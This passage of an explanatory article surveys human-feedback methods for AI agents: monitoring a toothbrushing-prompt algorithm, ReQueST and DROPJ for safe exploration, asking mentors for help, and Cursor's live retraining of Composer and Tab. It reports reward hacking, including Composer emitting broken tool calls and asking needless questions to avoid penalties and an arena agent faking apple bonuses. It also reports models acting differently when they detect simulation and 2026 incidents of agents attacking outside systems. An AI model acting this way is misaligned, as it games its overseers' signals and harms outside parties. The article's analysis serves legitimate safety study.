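| The algorithm's server went down | 2, over two days each | 23 and 24 | The phone followed its last saved schedule |
| The algorithm could not read its database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | A coin flip decided each prompt |
| App-use data were missing or unreadable | 2, over eight days in all | 1 each time | The system stored the data but did not learn from them |

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team detected such problems and sorts them by severity. Red issues threaten participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, yellow issues prevent the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green issues only need documenting for later analysis. Automatic emails reported most faults, and staff also checked a dashboard every day.

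The most instructive fault occurred outside the algorithm. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled on their phones. The central program had not waited long enough for the algorithm to finish, so it had sent some people blank schedules. The algorithm's decisions were fine, so checking them alone would not have revealed the fault. Someone also had to check which schedules had reached the phones.

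Trella and colleagues report that neither Oralytics nor MiWaves, a similar app meant to help young adults use less cannabis, ever assigned an unreasonable number of prompts. However, MiWaves briefly gave one participant the decision meant for another, after staff removed fraudulent participants without passing the change on to the algorithm. Such a mix-up hardly matters with prompts but could be serious with drug doses.

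The team's conclusion that monitoring safeguarded participants and ensured good data is somewhat generous. The trial lost the records of seven of its 79 participants, and the team gives failing to save necessary data as an example of a red issue. Neither the deployment paper nor the 2026 article lists this loss among the faults that monitoring caught.

### Whether the algorithm learned, and whether prompts helped

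An algorithm that chooses at random and updates on noisy data will sometimes, by luck, appear to have discovered something. Trella and colleagues tested for this in 16 states, covering every combination of morning or evening, poor or good recent brushing, few or many recent prompts, and whether the person had opened the app. For each state, they tracked the predicted benefit of a prompt, divided by its uncertainty, across the weekly updates. They then simulated the whole trial 500 times, assuming that prompts had no effect in that state. If the ratio in the real trial moved well away from those in the simulations, the algorithm had probably learned something true.

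They highlight three of the states. The algorithm learned that a prompt helped in the evening for people who had recently averaged about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, and the simulations suggest that this was real. It also learned that a prompt was not worth sending in the morning to people who were averaging about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. In the third state, a morning with poor brushing and frequent prompts, the predicted benefit rose over the trial, but this was probably chance rather than learning, because the simulated curves looked just the same.

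This is reasonable evidence that about 10,000 live decisions were enough to learn something. The researchers present it as plots, without a formal significance test. The 16 states all depend on the same five numbers, so they are not 16 separate confirmations. The simulated worlds also keep the assumption that a prompt can't make anyone brush less. There were hints in the pilot that prompts put some people off, but the comparison was not designed to detect this.

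Neither paper reports whether prompts improved brushing overall. The deployment paper leaves that to a separate analysis that the team specified before the trial, and the 2026 article is about monitoring. Each prompt was sent or withheld at random, with a known probability, so researchers can estimate a prompt's immediate effect by comparing sessions with and without one. They cannot tell whether people brushed better than they would have without the app, since all 79 participants had it.

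It is also unclear whether the algorithm needed to learn *during* the trial. The simulator could not supply people's reactions to prompts, so real people had to receive some, but sending prompts at random with 50% probability would also have collected those reactions. The team could have estimated the average effect faster this way, because the information from each decision is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a prompt. A decision made at 20% or 80% provides only 64% as much information as one made at 50%. The team could have used the data to work out a good policy after the trial.

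Trella and colleagues recommend live learning when people differ a lot in how they respond, or when the population changes over time. Live learning also lets current participants benefit from what the algorithm has learned so far. In Oralytics that benefit was probably small, because the simulated results changed little between pooled and separate learning.

### Seconds of brushing and guesses about annoyance

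The reward measures brushing because tooth decay takes too long to appear in a ten-week trial. Dentists recommend brushing all four quarters of the mouth, but the toothbrush can record this only when it is close enough to its docking station, and in an earlier pilot the data were available for about 82% of sessions. The designers left this measure out of the reward, so a person who brushes only the front teeth for two minutes earns the same reward as one who brushes the whole mouth for the same time. The reward also keeps rising until three minutes, although dentists recommend only two.

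The main problem in the trial was skipped sessions. Participants recorded no brushing in 48% of sessions, but when they did brush they averaged about 131 seconds of good brushing, more than the recommended two minutes. A prompt can therefore do the most good by getting someone to brush when they would otherwise have skipped. The reward doesn't distinguish this from lengthening sessions that are already long enough. A two-minute session that would otherwise have been skipped adds as much reward as 12 extra seconds in each of ten other sessions, although it is presumably better for the teeth.

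The algorithm has little opportunity for reward hacking because it has only one way to influence people, and its effect is rather weak. It can't, for example, persuade them to leave the brush running. These limits make an imperfect reward less dangerous.

The cost term is harder to defend as a measure of what people want. The designers never asked participants how annoying the prompts were. Experts chose the thresholds of 50% and 80%, and the 111-second figure was the median brushing time in ROBAS 2. The term also represents burden only as something that makes later prompts less effective, so someone who hates the reminders but obeys them would count as content.

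The penalty may have had little effect in practice. In three quarters of the trial data, the person's recent rate of prompts was 45% or lower, below the level at which any penalty applies. The penalty may have helped to keep the rate down, but so did the rule of sending a prompt with no expected benefit only about 30% of the time. The trial therefore provides little direct evidence on whether 80 and 40 were good guesses. Occasionally asking people whether they wanted fewer prompts would have taken little effort and tested the guesses directly.

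### The second phase

The team had planned to begin a randomised trial in spring 2025, but Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the official registration last updated in December 2025, lists a start date of January 2026 and an expected completion date of September 2027. The trial is open by invitation to 230 adults at community dental clinics in California. After two weeks of ordinary instructions, one group continues as before, while the other also gets personalised coaching through Oralytics. Both groups use the electric toothbrush, and the study lasts 19 weeks.

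This trial has a comparison group, so it can show whether the app as a whole improves brushing. It will not show how much the learning algorithm contributes, because the coached group also receives feedback and educational messages that the comparison group does not. Measuring the algorithm's contribution would require a third group that gets the same app and messages, but with prompts sent at random or on a fixed schedule.

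## Asking about imagined behaviour before acting

The toothbrushing algorithm could explore safely because its designers knew that neither of its two actions could do much harm. An agent with more freedom can reach states that nobody listed in advance. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it can only find out which of these states are dangerous by entering them and receiving a bad score, so a delivery robot would have to fall down stairs to learn to avoid them.

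Human feedback cannot prevent a harmful action if it comes after the agent has acted. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of what an agent had already done. This was harmless in video games and simulated robots, but a real robot would already have fallen by the time a person could warn against the behaviour.

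A person could instead judge behaviour that the agent has only simulated. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called *ReQueST*, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

### How ReQueST works

The method has six steps:

1. Collect recordings of the environment, for example from random movement or careful human demonstrations.
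2. Train a model on them to predict what follows each action. This *dynamics model* is a learned version of the transition function.
3. Use the dynamics model to compose short sequences of imagined behaviour.
4. Ask a person to label each step of these sequences as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. Train a reward model on the labels, then return to step 3 until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
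6. Let the agent act in the real environment, using the dynamics model to look ahead and the reward model to choose between possible futures.

Most random sequences would teach the reward model very little, so ReQueST searches for four kinds of useful ones:

- Sequences whose reward is uncertain, because the answer is likely to change the model.
- Sequences with the highest predicted reward. If the person sees one and calls it bad, they have caught a case of reward hacking before the agent could act on it.
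- Sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger that ordinary behaviour rarely produces.
- Sequences unlike any that the person has already labelled, which help early on, when the model's own estimates of uncertainty are poor.

To measure uncertainty, Reddy and colleagues train four copies of the reward model from different random starting values and compare their predictions:

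disagreement = average over the copies of KL(copy's prediction ‖ average prediction)

Suppose two of four copies give a state a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%. The average is 50% and the disagreement is about 0.37. If all four copies give 50%, the disagreement is zero, even though each copy's prediction is uncertain. The measure therefore favours questions on which the copies have learned different things over questions that are equally ambiguous to all of them.

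A search for the most useful sequence could produce nonsense, such as a car that jumps across the screen. ReQueST therefore maximises

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the sequence under the dynamics model)

where a larger λ demands more realism. In a car-racing game, the researchers had to restrict the search to sequences that the dynamics model considered possible, because the others were hard for a person to interpret.

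The designers also decide how cautious the agent should be. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues gave good states a reward of 1, unsafe states −10 and neutral states 0. With these rewards, entering a state that is either good or unsafe has a higher expected reward than staying in a neutral one only if the chance of danger is below about 9%. For the racing game they used 10, −1 and 0, so the agent would accept a risk of up to about 91%. They chose these numbers to stop the car from driving too timidly, which is reasonable because driving onto the grass in a simulation harms no one.

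### A trap the agent had never entered

In the navigation task, a dot moves around a square and has to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it starts in the lower left corner, near the goal, and seldom goes near the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get past the trap. A program with access to the correct answers simulated the person.

ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods used feedback only on states the agent had actually visited. They never learned about the trap, and their agents ended up in it in 75% of tests. But ReQueST's agent did not always reach the goal. The DeepMind blog post *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows a success rate of roughly 60 to 80%.

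The queries also exposed a mistake in the reward model. The first demonstrations contained neutral states in the corner and good ones further up and to the right, so the model predicted even higher rewards for states past the goal. ReQueST showed some of these states to the simulated user, who labelled them neutral.

This is a weaker test of safety than it sounds. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dot's rules of movement by hand, and a query could place it anywhere in the square, so the imagined world already included the trap and the method only had to generate a query about it. When they tested the reward models under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the methods based on real experience, and sometimes did worse.

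The racing game was a more realistic problem because the dynamics model had to learn from images. ReQueST's score peaked near 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Leaving out the queries about the worst predicted behaviour lowered performance the most in this game. But the recordings came from random driving, which can itself leave the road. Reddy and colleagues point out that one dynamics model can serve many later tasks, so a developer would take this risk only once. They add that safe demonstrations could replace random driving.

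### Apples and cliffs

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced both the random recordings and the simulated user with people. Their agent sees a 3D arena through a camera and has to eat three apples by walking up to them. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

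Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but not to fall. This produced 15,000 recordings of about 15 seconds each. Judging the imagined clips took only another ten hours. Contractors drew a curve below each video instead of choosing labels, raising it as the agent approached an apple and dropping it to the bottom if the agent came too close to the edge.

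The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's training had 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were mistakes by contractors making the recordings.

The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including the judging. The new agent was about as safe as the earlier one. It could learn to avoid falling without seeing a fall because contractors had walked near the edge, and the people judging the clips marked such positions as bad. This works only if danger is visible before it is too late. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state is very close to one in which the cup breaks.

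The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning favours ReQueST, because the contractors already knew that falling was bad, while the other agent had to discover it. A fairer comparison would have been an agent that copied the contractors by behaviour cloning. Rahtz and colleagues argue that the quality of the demonstrations would limit such an agent, but they did not test one.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward. It learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent used a reward model trained on human judgements, in which touching the blocks was bad, and it was the only agent that could do the task. The researchers had added a bonus for eating an apple, and the program counted an apple as eaten when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly fell. The agent sometimes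 collected this bonus without eating the apple, by walking up to it and turning sharply away.

The method was also far from ready for use around people. Planning one 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. The dynamics model could not stay accurate for a whole episode, so the researchers could not fully check an agent in simulation before letting it act. They chose some of the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge a developer could not do if the environment were dangerous.

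### Adding reasons to preferences

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same racing game and presents a faster way to produce the imagined clips. In its method, *DROPJ*, a person drives the car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately leaves the road some of the time. The program cuts this driving into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one they prefer.

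The answers become target probabilities for a Bradley–Terry reward model. If both clips are safe, the target for the preferred one is 0.75. If only one is safe, its target is 1. Two unsafe clips, or two equally good ones, get 0.5. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in total reward of

ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1

and training has no reason to make the difference any larger. No finite difference gives a probability of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. The agent should therefore give up some speed to stay on the road.

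Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that the reward model will prioritise safety. Their proof shows that a safety answer influences training more strongly when the model is undecided (twice as strongly, with these targets). This is a good reason to expect safer driving, but the proof gives no upper limit on the number of accidents.

The table compares the best model from each of four methods. DROS and DROPe are simpler versions of DROPJ that the researchers built to test its parts separately.

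| Method | Source of the clips | What the person provided | Judgements | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Automatic search | A label for each step | 3,675 | 102 minutes |
| DROS | Person driving | A label for each step | 2,205 | 61 minutes |
| DROPe | Person driving | A preference or a tie | 500 | 62 minutes |
| DROPJ | Person driving | Safety answers and a preference | 500 | 66 minutes |

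With ReQueST, the person also waited about four hours in total while it generated 75 clips, whereas the other methods required five minutes of driving. The resulting agent scored somewhat lower than the DROS agent, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.06).

Asking about safety had a clearer effect. The DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone, mostly because it slowed down for turns. It scored significantly lower than the DROPe car. When a second person answered the questions, the car averaged 2,086 points and never touched the grass. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached about 2,800 points, but the car spent roughly 50,000 time steps on the grass while learning.

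The researchers then added potholes and other cars, with a separate weight for each reason a person might give. Raising the weight of one danger usually made the agent avoid that danger more and the others less. But when the researchers lowered the weight of collisions, the agent also hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them. With all three dangers present, giving safety reasons more weight than ordinary ones no longer clearly helped. The agent had fewer collisions but spent more time on the grass and in potholes.

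DROPJ depends heavily on correct safety answers. It still worked well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, it worked to some extent with up to 10% wrong and broke down beyond 15%. The two people who answered the questions contradicted each other on only 2% of the safety-related pairs that both had answered. But both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, often because the clip was distorted or ambiguous, so the 2% figure leaves out many of the hardest cases. These results come from only two people and one video game, with ten test drives per model.

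### Dangers missing from the learned model

All these methods shift some of the risk to making the first recordings. Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe states during training, but they had already played the game 600 times to build the simulator, sometimes driving badly on purpose. They recommend that real recordings include past failures and controlled accidents, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier. For a robot that works near people, somebody would have to decide which accidents are acceptable to stage.

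If the recordings omit a danger, later questions may never reveal it. Suppose a robot's recordings include no wet floors. The dynamics model predicts that the robot will stop normally, the person watching the clip sees nothing wrong, and the reward model learns that the behaviour is good. Asking more questions does not help, because every clip comes from the same faulty dynamics model. ReQueST's measure of uncertainty does not help either, because it covers only disagreement between the reward models. ReQueST also favours realistic sequences, which can even steer the questions away from situations the recordings did not cover.

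Kazantzidis and colleagues tested some changes of this kind. Their car still drove well when they changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but did much worse when they changed both. It apparently relied on at least one familiar colour to recognise where to drive.

People made the recordings and judged the clips in these experiments, but there were no people in the agent's environment, so the dynamics model never had to predict how a person would react. An imagined conversation with one of the overly cooperative simulated customers described earlier could make a confusing reply look harmless. A human judge might notice that the reply was bad, but would be less likely to notice harm that appears only in how a real customer responds.

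### Fewer questions, better chosen

*Active learning* means choosing which examples to ask about. Suppose a path has 1,000 positions and is safe up to some point and dangerous after it. A program that asks about the middle position, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, finds the boundary in ten questions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Asking about random positions would typically take around a thousand. Human preferences are noisier than this and do not lie along a line, so active learning usually reduces the number of questions by much less.

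In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used about 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Their program chose pairs for which several reward models gave different predictions, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

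Later results are also mixed. ReQueST needed fewer labels than random sampling from the same dynamics model, although its labels came from a simulated user. Kazantzidis and colleagues chose pairs of clips at random because other methods showed no significant advantage in early trials. Those methods may not have helped because the person driving had already produced a varied set of clips. The number of labels is also a poor measure of effort, since 2,205 quick labels in their table took about as long as 500 comparisons.

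With language models, the program chooses which replies to show an annotator. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports results as good as or better than those from fixed datasets with as little as one sixth of the annotated data. Two of its methods favour pairs of replies with a large predicted difference in quality, because earlier work found that such pairs are good for training the assistant itself. Pairs about which the reward model is unsure might be better for training the reward model, so the most useful pairs to ask about depend on which of the two the developer wants to train.

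The saving may not carry over fully to human annotators. UltraFeedback, the dataset the method is named after, used GPT-4's ratings instead of people's, and a model is likely to be more consistent than a group of people. A developer would need to repeat the comparison with human labels to know how many hours of annotation the method saves.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee on the number of comparisons needed, which depends on the difficulty of the problem. Needing fewer labels matters most in fields such as medicine, where each label may require an expert. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies active learning during reinforcement learning, so the program can choose new examples to label as the model changes.

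These methods make it easier to learn what people prefer, but they do not reduce the number of harmless trials needed to show that serious accidents are rare.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent could also act normally in familiar situations and ask a person what to do in unfamiliar ones. This doesn't require a simulator, and theorists at Berkeley have worked out when it can be safe.

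Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions, each with some chance of an irreparable disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster altogether is the product of the chances for the individual decisions:

overall safety = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

If every decision is 99.9% safe, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them safely. At 99.99%, it has a 90% chance. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times.

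Their first result is that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor indefinitely or is almost certain to cause a disaster eventually. For example, an agent might face an endless series of rooms, each with one safe door and one deadly door. If earlier rooms give no clue about the next, the agent has to ask in every new room.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can approach its mentor's level of safety while asking about a smaller and smaller share of its decisions, provided the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn from examples in a setting where mistakes are harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that also try to earn a high reward, in environments where some actions have permanent consequences and the number of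 states is unlimited. The agent transfers what it learns between similar states.

In the 2025 result, both the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than the number of decisions. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of decisions, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 decisions (1%) and 1,000 in its first million (0.1%). It would ask less and less often but never stop entirely. The guarantee also applies to the long run, so it doesn't rule out an early disaster.

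The guarantee depends on a good mentor being able to answer in time and on similar states having similar dangers. The second condition is hard to ensure in conversation, where an agent may not ask about a customer who will react differently, because the transcript looks familiar.

Questions can demand a lot of human attention even when they are rare. An agent that makes one decision per second and asks about 1% of them interrupts somebody 36 times an hour and has to wait for each answer. A hospital might accept this, but users of a phone app probably would not.

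If the agent cannot recognise when it needs help, a person has to watch and decide when to step in. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) makes this easier by drawing the agent's predicted path on a screen, so that the supervisor can take over before a crash. Training then assumes that the supervisor's correction would also have been better at the next few predicted positions. If this assumption is applied too far ahead, the agent learns the wrong action, since steering left may be correct before a bend but not after it. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, Cai and colleagues report that their method needs fewer demonstrations and less monitoring, but the supervisor still has to watch throughout training.

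Developers can also stop training when agents do something unexpected, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026 after agents acted on real outside systems. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards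 in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

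## A coding assistant retrained on its live users

Cursor releases new versions of the AI models in its code editor to working programmers, records how they react, and trains the next version on those reactions. It does this several times a day, so programmers use each version before anyone can know how well it will work for them. Most companies train on fixed datasets or paid annotators' judgements, and release a new model every few months.

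### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. A wrong suggestion is only a small distraction, but at this scale it is worth training the model to recognize when to show nothing.

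One solution is a separate filter. According to Jain, an outside programmer found in 2022 that the rival assistant GitHub Copilot scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the user accepts with probability p, then

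expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of coding, they therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49, so nearly all of the improvement would come from interrupting users less often.

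### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole tasks, such as fixing a bug by reading files, running commands and editing the code. Jackson and colleagues call its live training *real-time RL*. Their main reason for it is that users are harder to simulate than computers.

Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model working on a simulated computer can sometimes detect that the environment is artificial and behave differently there, using tricks that raise its score.

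One cycle of live training takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. The editor records their reactions, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from their sessions.
3. Cursor's software converts the reactions into rewards.
4. Training uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
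5. Cursor runs the new version through automatic tests to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

Cursor keeps the details of its rewards secret. Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that users were happy or unhappy with what the model produced.

Live training comes last in Composer's development. Cursor built Composer 2 from an open model, Kimi 2.5, by training it on a large amount of code and then on many simulated tasks. Cassano says live training could not create such a model from scratch, because people would not use a bad model and so would give no feedback. Composer is therefore evidence that live training can improve a good assistant, but not that it can replace simulation.

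### Fresh reactions in large numbers

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient*, which makes actions that earned high rewards more likely and actions that earned low rewards less likely:

change in the network ∝ average of [reward × gradient of log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s. The gradient is the direction to adjust the network to make that action more likely. The formula is correct only if it averages over actions chosen by the current model, so Cursor needs on-policy data.

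Suppose an early version often suggests long blocks of code, users reject them, and training makes them rare. If Cursor keeps training on the old rejections, it will push the model further away from long suggestions without finding out whether the few that remain are good. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such stale data can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to collect new reactions for each step of training Tab.

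Live reactions are also very noisy. In simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the good attempts with the bad ones. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides part of Cursor's training infrastructure, points out that a real user gives the model only one attempt. If that attempt succeeds, the model may have done something clever or the task may have been easy. Differences in task difficulty average out only over many tasks, so each update needs a large batch of data.

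This makes the method expensive even for Cursor. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that processors sit idle for long periods during live training because each step must wait for new user reactions. A company with a few hundred users would have to wait much longer for each batch or accept much noisier updates.

### Small improvements in an A/B test

Cursor ran an *A/B test* of the result on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or confidence intervals, and did not say whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points.

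Chance is probably not the main problem, because Cursor has so many users. Suppose that 80% of edits persisted before and that the increase is relative, which brings the figure to about 81.8%. Detecting this increase takes about 7,500 independent edits per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Edits by the same programmer are not independent, so the required number would be higher, but Cursor could presumably still collect enough quickly.

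The figures are harder to interpret as evidence of better code. A faster assistant may annoy fewer people even if its code is no better. Cursor probably also trains on signals similar to those it reports, and an assistant can improve on its own training signal without improving in other ways, as happened with one of the simulated users described earlier. Cursor also did not compare live training with the same amount of extra training in simulation, so the test does not show how much the real users contributed.

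### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues are unusually open about two cases of reward hacking. The first involved *tool calls*, the formatted commands with which Composer reads files and runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer began to avoid negative rewards by producing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Training can produce this as follows. Suppose that Composer succeeds at a hard task 10% of the time, and that success earns 1 and failure −1. A normal attempt earns −0.8 on average, so training makes normal attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, other actions become more likely, including broken calls, which training never discourages. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

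In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed.

Jackson and colleagues do not explain the quirk, but an invented reward can show how it might arise. This reward gives −1 for an edit the user rejects and 0 for everything else. The table compares it with a reward that also gives 1 for an edit the user keeps.

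| Situation | Chance that the user keeps the edit | Editing, with penalties only | Editing, with credit for good edits | Asking, under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 30% | −0.70 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Same request after the user answers a question | 90% | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Clear request | 95% | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |

With penalties only, asking always earns more than editing, even when the user has already given a helpful answer to a first question. When good edits earn credit, the assistant does best to ask about the ambiguous request and make the edit once it has the answer.

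Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. Without that change, the behaviour could also have raised the share of edits that users keep, one of the figures in the A/B test. Suppose that users make 50 easy requests and 50 hard ones, each needing one edit, and keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones. If Composer attempts every request, users keep 70 of 100 edits, or 70%. If it asks questions instead of editing when a request is hard, they keep 45 of 50, or 90%, but end up with fewer good edits. Cursor's published results do not include the editing rate for the two groups in the test, so they cannot rule out a smaller effect of this kind.

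### Failures that users do not notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their code to work. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each attempted hack becomes a "bug report" about the training system.

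This is true of failures that users see quickly and that Cursor records correctly. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is in doubt when a model hacks the reward. Neither of Cursor's examples shows users exposing a hack. The original pipeline discarded broken tool calls however annoyed the user was, and monitoring revealed the drop in edits. A programmer who gets an unnecessary question can't see that other users are getting more of them too.

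Some failures would escape most users' notice. An edit could contain a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or a calculation that goes wrong only on 29 February. The assistant might weaken a test so that faulty code passes, or copy the same logic into three places, which works today but makes later changes difficult. A beginner might keep all these edits, and an experienced programmer in a hurry might keep some.

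Timing makes this worse, because Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security hole may take months to be discovered. If Cursor shipped a version every five hours, it would ship about 140 in a month, and a late complaint would be about a model it had long since replaced. Finding these failures takes security checks, code review and months of follow-up.

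Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. It will then be harder to tell which of the agent's many steps caused a bad result. i-SCOOP describes a partial remedy in the training of the later Composer 2.5. If the model calls a nonexistent tool, the training process inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and teaches the model to act without the hint as it would have with it.

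### Accepted code and code that lasts

GitHub has had similar trouble choosing a signal for Copilot. The company's *The road to better completions* explains that it first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

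*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives Tencent's code-completion model the programmer's finished code as an example to copy, which provides more information than a single reward. When the model receives a request, software records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks what the programmer writes in between until they move on. A language model cuts the result down to a suitable length, and the completion model learns to produce it directly.

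Over five months, the rate at which developers at Tencent Cloud accepted suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues call their production metrics "un-gamifiable", but GitHub's experience contradicts this. They also admit that the final code may be a quick hack that the programmer never meant to keep. When their data included too many cases where the right choice was to suggest nothing, the model became too passive, much as Composer did with its questions.

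### Learning from stored conversations

Jin and colleagues use stored conversations and learn from what users write instead of what they keep. Their approach, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction* (RLHI), first has a language model summarise each user's preferences from past chats. One version then picks out messages in which a user tries again with feedback, such as a complaint that an essay is too short. The model rewrites its reply to address the complaint and is trained to prefer the rewrite to the original.

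The other version also works when the user gave no feedback. The model writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them in light of the user's preferences. Training then favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest.

Ten people each compared replies at 50 points in real conversations. They preferred the two trained models to the original Llama-3.1-8B in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. This is a clear improvement, but there were only ten judges, and they were rating replies to other people's requests.

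The complaints contributed less than these results suggest. In an automatic comparison with ChatGPT's original replies, Llama won 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. Training it on new replies it had written without seeing the complaints still raised the figure to 46.3%, so about 14 of the 20 points gained did not depend on the complaints. The data also needed heavy filtering, and without a reward model to remove bad examples, the method gained only 2.5 points.

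Part of the difficulty may come from the rewritten chat logs, in which Llama's replies replaced ChatGPT's so that the model would not be trained on another company's output. A complaint that ChatGPT's essay was too short might therefore follow a Llama essay that was long enough. Cursor avoids this mismatch because its users react to the current model, but learning from stored conversations is safer because nobody has to work with an untested version. Jin and colleagues expect large gains from a live loop but have not tried one.

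### Learning from purchases

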